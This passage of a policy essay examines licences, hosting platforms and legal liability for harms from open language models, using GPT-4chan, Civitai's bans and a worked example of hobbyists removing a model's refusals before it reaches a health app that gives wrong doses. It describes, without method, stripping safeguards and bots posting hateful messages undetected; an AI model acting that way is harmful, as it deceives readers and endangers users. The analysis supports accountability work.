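Licence conflicts are common. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, traced 12,180 software projects back through 3,988 language models and 708 datasets, and found at least one conflict in 52% of the chains. Their broad definition includes missing licences and small differences between MIT and Apache 2.0, which programmers routinely combine. They reported 60 conflicts to developers, who confirmed 11 and fixed 8 of those. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model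 Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* covers only chains of models and reports that 34.8% of the licence patterns were incompatible. The figure rose slightly, to 36.8%, after software filled in missing entries, so better labelling alone would not remove the conflicts.

### The open-source objection

The open-source movement does not consider a licence open source if it forbids particular uses. The movement's basic freedoms include running a program for any purpose, and the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out discrimination against any field of work. There is also a practical argument against use restrictions. Companies know what the Apache 2.0 licence means, whereas use restrictions vary from model to model and are often vague. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, said in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that such restrictions may be well intended but "are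 difficult to interpret".

The restrictions can also prohibit good uses. BigScience's licence forbids generating text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. In BigScience's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected that this clause threatened work on hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, which might help people evade censors. BigScience promised to discuss the point. A later version of the licence for image generators omitted the clause.

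In response to the general objection, BigScience's members said they wanted outsiders to be able to study the model but did not think every use was acceptable. Jernite and colleagues describe the licence as one tool among several, alongside the model card and public regulation. Supporters have also tried to make licence terms more predictable. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) grouped 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types and found that almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking. McDuff and colleagues argue that tools to detect breaches are needed next. Existing scanners can detect that a program contains a particular model but not how someone is using it.

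The objectors are more convincing about enforcement. Someone who wants to harass people will ignore the licence, so vague wording mostly burdens careful companies. Henderson and Lemley would leave it to legislators to separate good uses from bad. But careful companies are also the most likely to build health apps, and a plain ban on medical advice might have led this one to choose another model. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) takes a similar middle position, that these licences can express commitments but need wider oversight alongside them.

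Some developers have since moved towards fewer restrictions. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. On 28 May 2026 the Linux Foundation published OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence covering copyright, patents, databases and trade secrets, and Nvidia has adopted it. Because the licence grants all of these rights, users don't have to work out which of them apply to model weights.

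### What hosts check

A host controls the download page, so it can stop downloads without going to court. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, passwords left in by mistake, and files in a format that can run hidden code when opened. It doesn't test how each model behaves, so both hobbyists' models would pass the scans.

Publishers on Hugging Face can gate a model, so that users must share their contact details and accept the terms, and sometimes wait for approval, before they download it. Gating strengthens the first link in RAIL's chain, because clicking "agree" is much better evidence of a contract than a licence file included with the model. It also gives the publisher a list of people to warn about faults. Hugging Face can label a model as unsuitable for some audiences, and its staff can disable models that break its content rules, often after a user complains.

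Civitai, which specialises in image generators, also scans files for malware. It rates the sample images on each page by how explicit they are and bans some subjects. It also lets visitors generate images on its own site, which makes it more than a host for that service.

A host can also use a licence as grounds for removing a model. In 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face took down models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and its staff publicly cited a section of the underlying project's licence. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* notes that the source of the takedown request was unclear. Hugging Face applied the licence without a lawsuit, but outsiders could not tell whose interests the removals served.

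### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan forum notorious for racism and other abuse. He called the result GPT-4chan, uploaded it to Hugging Face and used it to run bots on the same forum, where they posted about 15,000 messages in a day. Few readers realised at first that a language model was writing them.

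EleutherAI had released GPT-J under Apache 2.0, so it had no licence term to invoke against a hateful fine-tune. Hugging Face had to decide what to do as the host. It first restricted access and then disabled downloads, but kept the page and its public discussion up. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning the bots. Others thought the model itself had some value for studying online hate. Kilcher pointed out that it beat GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so a host that relied on that benchmark would have had no reason to block the model.

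By then, people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies later appeared on the Internet Archive.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai tightened its restrictions under outside pressure. For years, its users had shared small add-on models that made an image generator reproduce a particular person's face, and many people used them to make sexual images of women without consent. In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people, citing payment companies' demands and new laws on such images. Its card processor still stopped serving it that month because of the remaining adult content. In July, Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom, saying it could not afford to comply with the country's Online Safety Act.

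The payment companies achieved in weeks what years of complaints had not. But they are not accountable to anyone in the derivation chain, and they are concerned with their own legal and commercial risk, so they would have no particular reason to notice a free text model that gives wrong doses.

In July 2025, journalists at 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had re-uploaded them, often under names that hid whom they depicted.

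### When a host must act

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to hosts of all sizes since February 2024. A host is not liable for illegal material a user has stored if the host doesn't know about it, or acts quickly once it does. Hosts have no general duty to monitor uploads, but they must give people a way to report illegal content. A report counts as knowledge if a careful host could see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A host that removes something must normally tell the uploader why.

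A host's duty to remove material under the Act depends on whether the material is illegal, and a dangerous model often isn't. If the injured user reported the merged model, Hugging Face could remove it under its own rules, but the Act would probably not require it to, since no general law forbids publishing weights that lack refusals or give bad medical advice. The collective could instead report a breach of its licence. But the breach would be a copyright infringement only if copyright protects weights, and a host could not reasonably be expected to decide that from a complaint form.

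Other cases are clearer. Weights that reproduce abuse images would be illegal, and a page that sells an image generator the EU now bans might be too.

The AI Act does not place a provider's duties on a platform that only hosts a model. The Commission treats the uploader as the provider, and the host neither developed the model nor offers it under its own name. The Act also leaves the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts intact. If the law treated hosts as providers, Hugging Face would need a copyright policy and a training-data summary for models it knew nothing about, and would probably stop accepting uploads from strangers. The protection does not cover the host's own work, so Hugging Face can be the provider of models that its own staff train and release.

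### What removal achieves once copies exist

Removing a model from a hosting platform does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting the leaked Llama weights but gave up as copies multiplied and people contested the requests. A determined user can usually find a copy of a well-known model.

Removing a model works better against casual use, because most people look for models on one or two large sites and an obscure model may have few other copies. Removal can even affect some finished products. The programs in Jewitt and colleagues' study load models by their names on Hugging Face, so if a model disappears, new installations will fail until somebody chooses a replacement. If the health company's software fetched the merged model this way, the failure might be the company's first sign that something was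 wrong. But a business would normally save its own copy, in which case the company wouldn't notice the removal.

A host that deletes a model may destroy evidence, since it could be removing the only public copy. Hugging Face handled GPT-4chan better in this respect. It blocked downloads but kept the page, where visitors could learn why the model was gone. In the health app case, a host could do the same, keep the files and account records for a court, and put a warning on every model that lists the faulty one as its parent. The warnings would miss the many derivatives that list no parent.

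## How should responsibility be divided along the chain?

Since licences and hosting platforms pass few duties along the chain, legislators and courts have to decide who carries them. Rival proposals name six candidates: the company that deploys the model, the original releaser, whoever controlled the part that failed, whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, a named steward, and those who profit. They disagree partly because someone who could have prevented an injury may be unable to pay for it. For example, a hobbyist who could have prevented an injury with one line of text may have no money to compensate the victim.

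### Who should do the safety work?

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a workshop the non-profit held with GitHub in April 2024, gives the most detailed list of tasks. It assigns each of 15 safety measures to one or more lead actors, sometimes with others to support them.

| Actor | In the running example | Leads on | Supports | Typical tasks |
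|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The collective | 12 | 0 | Filter data, test the model, release it in stages |
| Model adapter | The hobbyists and the merge author | 1 | 7 | Add safeguards for a particular use |
| Hosting service | Hugging Face | 5 | 1 | Moderate uploads, act on reports |
| Application developer | The company | 6 | 1 | Filter answers, monitor use, penalise misuse |

The people who removed the refusals and merged the results would lead on only one measure. That measure includes checking that an altered model stays safe for its intended use, but someone who uploads an all-purpose model may have no particular use in mind. Partnership on AI suggests that adapters may deserve closer attention from policymakers as their role matures. They already deserve it, because fine-tuning and merging easily weaken safeguards.

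The collective would lead on 12 measures, including watching public forums for misuse and publishing regular reports on how people use the model. Meta could do all this, but the organised part of BigScience had ended before BLOOM's public release. Some of the tasks are also impossible. Partnership on AI concedes that a developer cannot shut down the systems other people build from its published weights.

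The guidance is voluntary and does not cover compensation, but it separates recklessness from deliberate misuse, such as removing safeguards. Ordinary product-safety rules may work on a careless company, but Partnership on AI thinks deliberate misuse may also call for public precautions, such as better security at biology laboratories.

### The company that deploys the model

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a "liability matrix" based on whether a product keeps changing after launch and whether problems come from outside events or from people's behaviour.

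| Source of the trouble | Product fixed at launch | Product updated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Outside events, such as data going out of date | Developer | Developer |
| Behaviour, such as attacks or attempts to game the system | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

Their example of a fixed product is a camera that reads number plates at a car park. If the country redesigns its plates, the developer should supply an update. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. For open-source AI, they would put liability first on the deployer who adapts the model for a specific purpose.

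There is a good case for starting with the company in the running example, because it could test the app's health advice and the injured user can find it. The EU's Product Liability Directive leads to much the same result. Kretschmer and colleagues add that heavy liability for developers would favour large firms, which can bear the legal risk more easily.

But the matrix has no place for someone who adapts a model without deploying it, as both hobbyists did. Kretschmer and colleagues also acknowledge that the last business in contact with the user may lack the knowledge or power to repair a fault. Cen and colleagues relay the term "accountability horizon" for part of this problem, which is that firms see little of the supply chain beyond the partners they have contracts with. The health company has no such contracts, so it can see only a file and an account name.

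This is a good reason not to rely on the company to repair the model. It is a weaker reason to excuse the company from paying, because it could have chosen a better-documented model or withdrawn the app.

### The original releaser

Holding the deployer responsible first doesn't work when the deployer is the wrongdoer. A terrorist who runs a model at home, for example, will not compensate anybody. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) therefore argue that the original developer should be held responsible for catastrophes that follow from the release of its weights, whoever causes them.

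The proposal is modelled on nuclear power, where a plant's owner pays for an accident regardless of fault. Legislators would set a threshold of deaths or economic damage, perhaps as a fraction of the toll of Covid-19. A developer would be liable for harm above that threshold if there was evidence that the risk was known, even if its model had contributed only indirectly. The rule would cover stolen weights as well as published ones. Developers would have to carry insurance or face severe criminal penalties, and insurers would charge more for models with dangerous abilities.

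Gopal and colleagues argue that the alternative is to blame the unknown person who removed the safeguards. They quote the opposing view, from a Brookings article, that "developers cannot realistically monitor for and prevent misuse once they release a model". That is true, but it also shows why the decision to release matters so much, since a developer has to take its precautions before it loses control of the model.

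The insurance requirement is harder on volunteers. Gopal and colleagues say that a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure, and the collective's small model might qualify. But somebody would have to pay for the tests needed to convince an insurer. The premium for a more capable model might be more than any collective could raise. This is deliberate, since the proposal is meant to make dangerous releases expensive. A legal cap on liability would make insurance easier to find but leave the public to bear any loss above the cap.

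This rule would not help the user of the health app, whose injury is far below any such threshold. Some bills before the US Congress would hold developers liable for a wider range of harms.

### Whoever controlled the part that failed

Many people would find it fairest for each party to answer for its own work. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a register that ties each AI system to an identified legal person and records who controls each of its layers, from the computers it runs on to the log of what it did. Whoever controlled the layer that failed would be liable.

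*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) also divides responsibility by layer, but grades it by intent. Different parties choose what a model should optimise, train it, deploy it, use it and monitor it afterwards. The more specifically a party intended a kind of output, or could have foreseen it, the more responsibility that party should bear for it. Hilbert compares a model's developer to the maker of a die, who chooses the possible results and their odds but not any particular roll. On this view, adequate warnings could move responsibility from the developer of an open model to the people who deploy and use it.

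In the running example, the collective would answer for its data and its release, each hobbyist for removing the refusals, the merge author for the combination, and the company for its instructions and its choice of audience. Merging complicates this division because it blends several people's work in the same weights. Reed and colleagues warn that some risks come from how several parties' technologies interact and appear only in use. They would still hold the business that uses the AI mainly responsible, but would also consider what everyone else contributed, knew and could have prevented.

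Tying liability to control can also reward people for giving up control. Blycha and colleagues cite the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who points out that under agency law the operator of an AI agent might escape liability by failing to supervise it. A merge author who runs no tests and keeps no records could try the same defence.

A party that pays only for the damage nearest to it may also choose an action that causes more damage overall. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026) studies firms that have to cancel contracts after a disruption. Suppose a firm can cancel one contract at a cost of 1.1 with no further effects, or cancel another at a cost of 1 and set off nine more cancellations that also cost 1 each. If it pays only for the immediate loss, it will choose the second option, saving itself 0.1 but causing a total loss of 10.

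Gudmundsson and colleagues show that firms choose well if each owes a fixed share of the total loss, no matter where the loss occurs. But the firms in their model agree on the shares beforehand, which strangers on Hugging Face have not done, and must pay even if the disruption never reaches them. The example still shows why a hobbyist should not be able to ignore what happens to an AI model after uploading it.

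### Whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply

Economists often focus more on who could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost than on who did what. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws this principle from Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law. If the party that could have avoided the harm most cheaply has to pay for it, society gets the most safety for the money it spends.

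Who can fix a fault most cheaply can depend on how many companies use the model. Suppose 1,000 companies plan to build health apps on the collective's model, and each could check and correct its dosing advice for 2,000 euros. Together they would spend 2,000,000 euros, so if the collective could fix the same fault before release for 50,000 euros, it would be by far the cheapest avoider. If only one company ever used the model, that company would be the cheapest avoider. The collective cannot know in advance how many companies will use its model, and it has no income to pay for the fix in either case.

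The right division also depends on the kind of harm. Filtering by the collective may be the cheapest way to keep a model from helping with a biological weapon, while a hobbyist could warn people about missing refusals at no cost. But the warning works only if the company reads it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party with nothing to lose will do too little. If the collective alone had to pay for harm from wrong doses, the company would have less reason to check the documents it gave the model.

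### A named steward

An injured person needs someone to claim compensation from. Blycha and colleagues describe "orphan" AI agents, whose deployers have dissolved, died, made themselves anonymous or never existed as legal persons. They would let an agent do business only if a registered person was answerable for it, much as a company must register before it can trade. EU law already makes someone answerable when it treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider or gives duties to an open-source steward.

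A steward would suit a volunteer collective. EleutherAI's institute, for example, can answer questions, hire testers and buy insurance, so most volunteers can contribute without taking on those jobs. A steward needs power over releases to prevent harm, and money or insurance to compensate anyone who is harmed. No sensible volunteer will take the post if it risks personal ruin.

A derivation chain also has no one to appoint a steward. The register proposed by Blycha and colleagues would not necessarily fill that gap, because it is designed for AI agents that act, and a merged model on a download page does nothing until someone runs it. If registration became compulsory only when someone ran the model, the health company would be the registered person, and the rule would have much the same effect as starting with the deployer.

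### Those who profit

Businesses could come to rely on open models without paying for their upkeep, as they did with OpenSSL. One remedy is a fee on businesses that profit from the models, which would fund safety work, insurance or compensation.

Hilbert points to American precedents. A tax on every vaccine dose pays for a compensation fund, and nuclear operators must contribute to a common insurance pool. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay the health app's user without anyone having to find out which version of the model introduced the fault. If 2,000 companies used open models for health advice and the fund expected five claims of 1,000,000 euros a year, each company would owe 2,500 euros a year, plus a share of the cost of running the fund.

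A flat charge is flawed because a company that tests its app thoroughly pays as much as one that doesn't. The fund could charge riskier companies more, or reclaim its money from careless ones, but then it would need to investigate them. The fund would also need something measurable to charge for. Manufacturers know how many doses they sell, but nobody knows how many copies of an open model are in use. A charge on revenue from AI products would be easier to collect than one on downloads, but it would miss companies that use models only internally.

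### Calculating each party's share

Unless one party is going to bear the whole loss, somebody has to work out the shares. Economists often use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains it as the average of what a party adds over all the orders in which the parties could arrive. With $n$ parties, party $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{all orders}} \big[v(B_i \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i)\big]$$

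where $B_i$ is the set of parties who arrive before $i$, and $v$ is the harm that a given set of parties would cause by themselves.

Suppose the user asked the health app how to do something dangerous, and a model with its refusals intact would have declined. The harm could not have happened without the collective, the merge author, the company and at least one of the two fine-tuners. The five parties can be added in 120 different orders, and in each order the party who completes the set needed for the harm is assigned responsibility for all of it.

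The first hobbyist completes the set only by arriving fourth, after the collective, the merge author and the company but before the other hobbyist. That happens in 6 of the 120 orders, or 5%. The second hobbyist's share is also 5%. The remaining 108 orders divide equally among the other three parties, at 36 orders or 30% each. For a loss of 1,000,000 euros, the shares are:

| Party | Share | Amount |
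|---|---|---|
| Collective | 30% | 300,000 euros |
| Merge author | 30% | 300,000 euros |
| Company | 30% | 300,000 euros |
| First hobbyist | 5% | 50,000 euros |
| Second hobbyist | 5% | 50,000 euros |

*Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* applies the Shapley value to firms that fixed prices together and gives some reasons to think it fair. Two firms pay the same if their membership of the cartel had identical effects, the shares add up to the victim's full compensation, and each firm's total is the same whether a court deals with several losses together or separately. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses similar conditions to divide a group's blame among its members, and the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies them.

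### "Someone else would have done it"

The hobbyists owe so little because either of them would have been enough. With only one hobbyist, all four parties would have been necessary and each would have owed 25%. The second hobbyist's arrival reduces the first one's share to 5% and gives the pair a combined share of 10%, although neither has behaved any better. If the merge had contained $m$ such fine-tunes from different people, their combined share would have been

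$$\frac{6}{(m+1)(m+2)(m+3)}$$

which for ten fine-tuners is about 0.35%. They would owe roughly 350 euros each.

A hobbyist could exploit this by uploading two harmful versions under different names, which would cut their total share from 25% to 10%. A court would therefore have to count each person once, however many accounts they used.

Ferey and Dehez (2016) argue in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* that a person can contribute to a harm that would have happened without them. When two fires join and neither was necessary for the damage, the Shapley value assigns half the loss to each person who started one. A stricter test of causation would hold neither hobbyist responsible, because the harm would still have happened if either one had not acted.

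The strict test can also encourage carelessness. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, show that each person has a reason to be careful if they expect everyone else to be careful. But if each hobbyist expects the other to remove the refusals, neither expects to pay for doing the same, so both may do it. Shapley shares remove this problem when people act at the same time. That roughly describes two hobbyists working separately, but not the company, which acts last and can inspect what the others did.

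A hobbyist might go further and argue that, since thousands of people remove refusals, some stranger would have done it anyway. This doesn't affect the calculation, which includes only people who took part. That seems right, because the merge author could equally say that someone else would have merged the models, and the company could say that a competitor would have launched the app. If the excuse worked for all of them, nobody would have caused the injury. The excuse is more relevant to whether the collective was careless to release its model, since the release may have added little danger if an equally capable model without refusals was already public.

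### Cause and fault

The shares above measure causation, not fault, and few people would call them a fair measure of blame. The collective owes 300,000 euros even if it filtered its data, tested its model and warned everyone that fine-tuning could remove the refusals, while a hobbyist who removed them on purpose owes 50,000.

Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, suggest that courts can divide damage by causation or by degree of misconduct, and that a weighted Shapley value can produce unequal shares. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* supports a two-step process from American law, in which a court divides the loss first by causation and then by responsibility.

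Another approach, used by Lando and Schweizer, counts only the careless parties. It compares what happened with what would have happened if various parties had taken proper care. If the collective was careful, it would owe nothing, while the merge author and the company would owe about 417,000 euros each and the hobbyists about 83,000 each. If only the company was careless, it would owe everything.

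So before a court can apply the formula, it still has to make the difficult decisions about which parties were necessary and whose conduct was careless.

### When somebody cannot pay

Suppose all five parties are liable, which they would not be under the EU's directive, and a court accepts the 30, 30, 30, 5 and 5% shares. The collective has no money, and nobody can identify the merge author. If each party owes only its own share, the user recovers 300,000 euros from the company and 100,000 from the hobbyists, but loses the other 600,000.

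Joint and several liability protects the user from this because, as *Responsibility and blame* notes, a party who can pay has to cover the share of one who can't. The company would pay the user 1,000,000 euros, then seek 700,000 back from the others but recover only the hobbyists' 100,000.

Some American states use a compromise that shares out the missing amounts among the parties who can pay, in proportion to their own shares.

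| Rule | Company finally bears | Each hobbyist bears | User's uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | 300,000 | 50,000 | 600,000 |
| Joint and several liability | 900,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Missing shares redistributed | 750,000 | 125,000 | 0 |

Joint liability also helps the user, who no longer has to trace the merge author. The company has to do that if it wants its money back, and it can search more easily because it knows where it got the model. Hilbert would also shift some of the burden of proof to the company. If an AI system caused a foreseeable kind of harm, a court would presume that it was defective unless the company showed otherwise. One of Hilbert's examples is a health chatbot that answers a neutral question with dangerous misinformation, when nobody can trace the answer to one design decision.

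But joint liability could ruin a volunteer. If the company went bankrupt, the user could demand the full 1,000,000 euros from a hobbyist who owned a house and whose share was 50,000. A legislator could avoid this by making businesses jointly liable and volunteers liable only for their own shares. The user would then bear the risk of the company's bankruptcy, unless the law also required the company to carry insurance.

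### How the principles compare

| Who answers | Incentive to take care | Compensation of victims | Effect on volunteers | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Strong for the company, weak for everyone before it | Good if the company is solvent | Light, unless they deploy the model themselves | That the product caused the harm |
| Original releaser, for catastrophes | Strong before release | Good up to the limit of the insurance | Could stop them releasing capable models | That the model contributed and the risk was known |
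| Whoever controlled the part that failed | Shared, but weak where parts interact | Poor if that person is missing or penniless | Depends on their part | Which part failed |
| Cheapest avoider | Strong for one party, weak for the others | Depends on that party's money | Heavy if a volunteer is cheapest | What each precaution would have cost and achieved |
| Named steward | Depends on the steward's powers | Depends on the steward's insurance | Light for members, heavy for an unpaid steward | Who held the post and what they had to do |
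| Those who profit | Weak unless charges follow risk | Best, if the fund has enough money | Light | That the harm is of a kind the fund covers |

Proof is a particular problem in a derivation chain. Dividing liability by layer looks fair, but somebody has to show which layer failed, and the makers probably never kept the records needed to do so. Finding the cheapest avoider is harder still, since a court would have to estimate the cost of precautions that nobody took. An injured person would have to prove much less if claims started with the deployer or a fund.

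Those two principles would both hold the health company responsible, because it deployed the model and profited from it. They would conflict if a volunteer had built the app and given it away. A deployer-first rule would make the volunteer liable for the whole 1,000,000 euros, and the user would probably recover very little. A fund could pay the user in full, but the money would come from businesses that had never heard of the app, and the volunteer would have no financial reason to test the next version.
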